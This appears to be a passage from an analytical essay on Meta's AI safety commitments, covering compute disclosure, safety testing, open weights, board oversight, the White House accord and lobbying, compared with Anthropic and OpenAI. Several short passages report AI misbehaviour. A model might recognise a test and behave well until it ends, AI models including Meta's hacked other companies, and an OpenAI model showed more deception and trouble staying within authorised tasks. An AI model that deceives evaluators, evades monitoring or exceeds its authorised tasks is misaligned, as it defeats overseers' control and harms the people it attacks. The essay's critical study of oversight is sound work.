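Meta could settle much of this by publishing a breakdown, but a single percentage would be nearly useless. Imagine that a company has 100 units of AI compute and divides it as follows:

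| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Ranking ads and posts | 45 |
| Running chatbots and agents for customers | 15 |
| Training new models | 25 |
| Experiments designed by researchers | 10 |
| Experiments designed by AI | 5 |

Meta could claim that 85% of its compute serves people by including training, on the grounds that customers will use the new models. A critic who counted only chatbots and agents would get 15%. The share for self-improvement similarly ranges from 5% to 40%, depending on what one includes. A useful disclosure would give the amount for each use and let readers decide how to add them up.

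It would also need a rule for work that serves a user and improves the company's AI at the same time, such as when a Meta engineer asks Muse Code to speed up the training of the next Muse model. That work should count as self-improvement, because otherwise a lab could automate its research and report all of it as customer service.

A quarterly average can also hide short periods of heavy use. A lab that used every chip for self-improvement for three weeks of a quarter, and none for the other ten, would report a share of about 23%. Those three weeks might be the most dangerous of the year, so the disclosure should include the highest weekly share as well as the average.

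Finally, someone outside the company should check the figures. Data centres keep records of which jobs ran on which chips, and an auditor could sample them without publishing research secrets. If Meta objects that rivals could learn from the breakdown, it could round the published shares to the nearest five percentage points, which would probably protect it well enough. OpenAI already publishes a measure of its models' progress that is at least as sensitive.

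### Safety tests and what they cover

Meta announced its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Under it, Meta assesses whether a model would help someone cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack or with chemical or biological weapons. If the model would help significantly, Meta does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. If it would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, and safeguards cannot prevent this, Meta stops developing it.

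ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, found no material change to the framework's provisions in August 2026. But it compared versions of Meta's announcement, so it could have missed a revised framework that Meta published elsewhere.

The 2025 framework was about people misusing AI, while Wang is worried about AI that nobody controls. Meta's tests have since moved closer to his concern. PPC Land reports that the safety report for Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, covered loss of control as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological risk. Tests for loss of control usually check whether a model tries to evade monitoring or resist shutdown. They are useful for today's models, but a much more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

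By early August, Chan and Ortutay report, AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and one of those models was Meta's. The hack proves that Meta's precautions as a whole had failed to keep a model within bounds, even one far less capable than a superintelligence. Chan and Ortutay do not identify the model, so the hack does not prove that the July report was wrong. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Wang raised much the same doubt in his November essay.

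Zuckerberg partly addressed this in August, when he wrote that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if self-improving AI gave any indication of harmful behaviour. The hack may not meet that condition, since Chan and Ortutay report nothing to suggest that the model was improving itself. But Zuckerberg did not say what would meet it, and five weeks later he argued that each lab could act alone.

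Meta's model card for Muse Wonder, which describes the model and its risks, reports chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Publishing this is good practice because outsiders can then see how much depends on the safeguards working. A company can refuse dangerous requests and filter answers as long as the model runs on its own servers, but anyone who obtains the weights can remove those protections.

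Outside testers could catch problems that Meta's staff miss. Business Times reports that Zuckerberg called third-party testing and auditing "industry best practice" and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs already used it "in several areas". He also wanted a larger and more diverse group of evaluators. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, interprets this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which critics accuse of preferring evaluators with close links to the company. The concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who depends on a lab's goodwill may be slow to condemn its models.

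But Zuckerberg did not name the areas or say how much the evaluators can see. Sam Altman went further by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access", Giella reports. The difference matters for self-improvement, which happens inside a company before any release. An outsider who receives a finished model cannot observe how an earlier model helped build it.

Zuckerberg suggested that all frontier labs give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then learn what a model can do weeks or months before its release. He wanted to let them find and fix weaknesses in critical systems without delaying the public's access, so the proposal is mainly a defence against hackers. It could be adapted to Wang's concern if the government also tested the checkpoints for signs that a model was escaping its developers' control.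 Zuckerberg did not commit Meta to sharing checkpoints on its own.

### Muse Spark Open and the case for publishing weights

Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta published in August, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single consumer graphics card, according to Heath. Muse Spark Open followed in October, the month before Wang's warning.

The best argument for open weights is that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Zuckerberg made this argument in 2024, when he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future is no admirer of Zuckerberg, but he told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about this. Lane thinks people need shared access to capable AI to protect systems such as voting and public benefits against AI hackers. Zuckerberg cites the example of Hugging Face,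 which relied on openly available models to patch its weaknesses after an attack. Open weights also let outside researchers examine how a model works internally, which could help them find better ways to control AI.

The best argument against them is that nobody can recall a published model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that Giella describes, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their AI systems in an emergency. Meta could switch off the Muse agent on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot switch off copies of Muse Spark Open on thousands of other people's machines. If Meta asked the owners of those machines to delete the model, one who ignored the request could keep it running.

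The case for openness seems stronger for the models Meta has published so far. Meta released Muse Spark Open in the same month as Muse Wonder, a larger model whose weights Meta kept closed. Muse Spark Open is very far from the AI Wang imagined, which would be a thousand times more capable than people. It could help criminals, but it is unlikely to take control of anything by itself.

That judgement will change as models improve, as Zuckerberg himself has said. According to Fortune, he acknowledged on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model. In his 2025 memo he promised to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) took as a sign that Meta might scale back its openness. If superintelligence is arriving, as Wang wrote, so is the change Zuckerberg described. Meta can publish Muse Spark and warn about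 superintelligence without contradicting itself, but it has not said what test result would make it stop publishing.

### The board committee

Meta's promise of independent oversight is more specific than most of its commitments. Zuckerberg announced in August that directors would have power over release criteria, and Heath explains that a new, independent committee of the board will hold that power. The committee could block a release that Zuckerberg wanted, which no outside tester can do.

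The committee's weakness is that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him decide who sits on the board, so a director who blocked a major launch might soon be removed. Heath calls the committee "a meaningful internal check" but thinks the real test will be whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest.

Zuckerberg's views on speed add to that pressure. In the essay announcing the committee, he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk. PPC Land notes the tension between this view and a review between training and release, which may itself take weeks. If the committee accepted his argument, it would need a very serious reason to ask for more time.

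PPC Land suggests checking the promise by seeing whether Meta publishes the criteria and discloses the committee's reviews. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, the Muse agent and Muse Wonder within about nine weeks of announcing the committee, so the committee had plenty to review. Even a one-page notice for each release, giving the criteria and any objections, would let outsiders see whether the directors had done more than approve what management proposed.

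### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Zuckerberg and other AI executives met President Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the title does not mean the companies agreed on what to do about AI that surpasses people.

The accord became more concrete two months later. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

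Hiring an auditor may be the most important of Meta's outside commitments, because an auditor could examine systems that Meta never releases. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors will at first have no common rules to apply. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether the standards cover self-improvement and whether the auditors may publish what they find. If the auditors report only to the company that pays them, the public will have little reason to be reassured.

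Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline breaks a promise to the president but not a law. The deadline came after Wang's essay, so he could not have cited it in November.

### What Meta asks of lawmakers

Meta, however, has lobbied mostly for faster AI development and fewer restrictions. In August Zuckerberg asked the US government to avoid slowing American labs, to speed up the building of power plants and data centres, and to loosen the rules on training data. He defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and opposed restrictions on foreign open models. He did support export controls on chips, which slow China's labs. PPC Land observes that these controls constrain Meta's competitors but don't reduce Meta's own chip supply.

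Meta has also joined other companies in lobbying for open models. In July 2026 it was one of 77 firms, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, that signed a letter supporting them, amid accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open weights. According to Kitson, people close to the White House endorsed Zuckerberg's September post against a slowdown. In September 2025 Meta set up a political action committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

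Meta was more willing to sign a European code on labelling AI-generated content than one with a safety chapter on loss of control. It declined to sign the latter, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. A year later it signed the labelling code, five days before the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act took effect. Companies that break those duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

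Meta can consistently argue that laws delaying American releases would help China or concentrate power in fewer companies. Its lobbying is harder to reconcile with Wang's claim that the coming year will greatly affect the world humanity ends up living in. If he is right, that year's legislation matters a great deal, and Meta is using its influence mainly to keep development fast.

### How Meta compares with Anthropic and OpenAI

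Amodei announced Anthropic's main steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also set out his views on what AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

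OpenAI had earlier shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In the table, "binding" means that a law requires the step. "Voluntary" means that the company has taken the step or formally agreed to it but could reverse it, and "only stated" means that it has recommended the step without committing to it.

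| Company | Step | What it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delayed the Muse agent by several months | Product launch | Voluntary |
| Meta | Most compute for serving people | Self-improvement | Only stated |
| Meta | Safety framework and safety reports | Development and release | Voluntary |
| Meta | Outside testing "in several areas" | Testing | Voluntary |
| Meta | Board committee to approve release criteria | Release | Voluntary |
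| Meta | Unfinished models for government review | Development | Only stated |
| Meta | Labelling AI-generated content in the EU | Labelling | Binding |
| Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety team and outside auditor by 31 December | Internal controls | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks | Development | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Self-improvement | Voluntary |
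| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | Release | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models in September | Development | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Shared limits on capabilities | Development | Only stated |

The only binding rule concerns labels. Every measure in the table that might prevent a loss of control depends on the companies choosing to keep it, and this is as true of Anthropic and OpenAI as of Meta.

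Meta delayed an agent that ran on a model it had already released, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most capable models. It is also better documented that OpenAI shelved its release for safety reasons than that Meta delayed its agent for them, because the reports on OpenAI describe what the tests found.

The rivals' sacrifices were small too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving its predecessor. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good.

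Meta's compute rule could restrain self-improvement more than any of these measures if Meta made it precise. A fixed limit on the share of compute used for self-improvement would reduce the amount available every day, not just for two weeks after each new model. Meta would also need to cap the total amount, because a fixed share grows as the company adds chips. It could adopt both limits, publish the figures and let the auditor it has promised to hire check them. Meta could do this without waiting for its rivals, as Zuckerberg says a responsible lab should.
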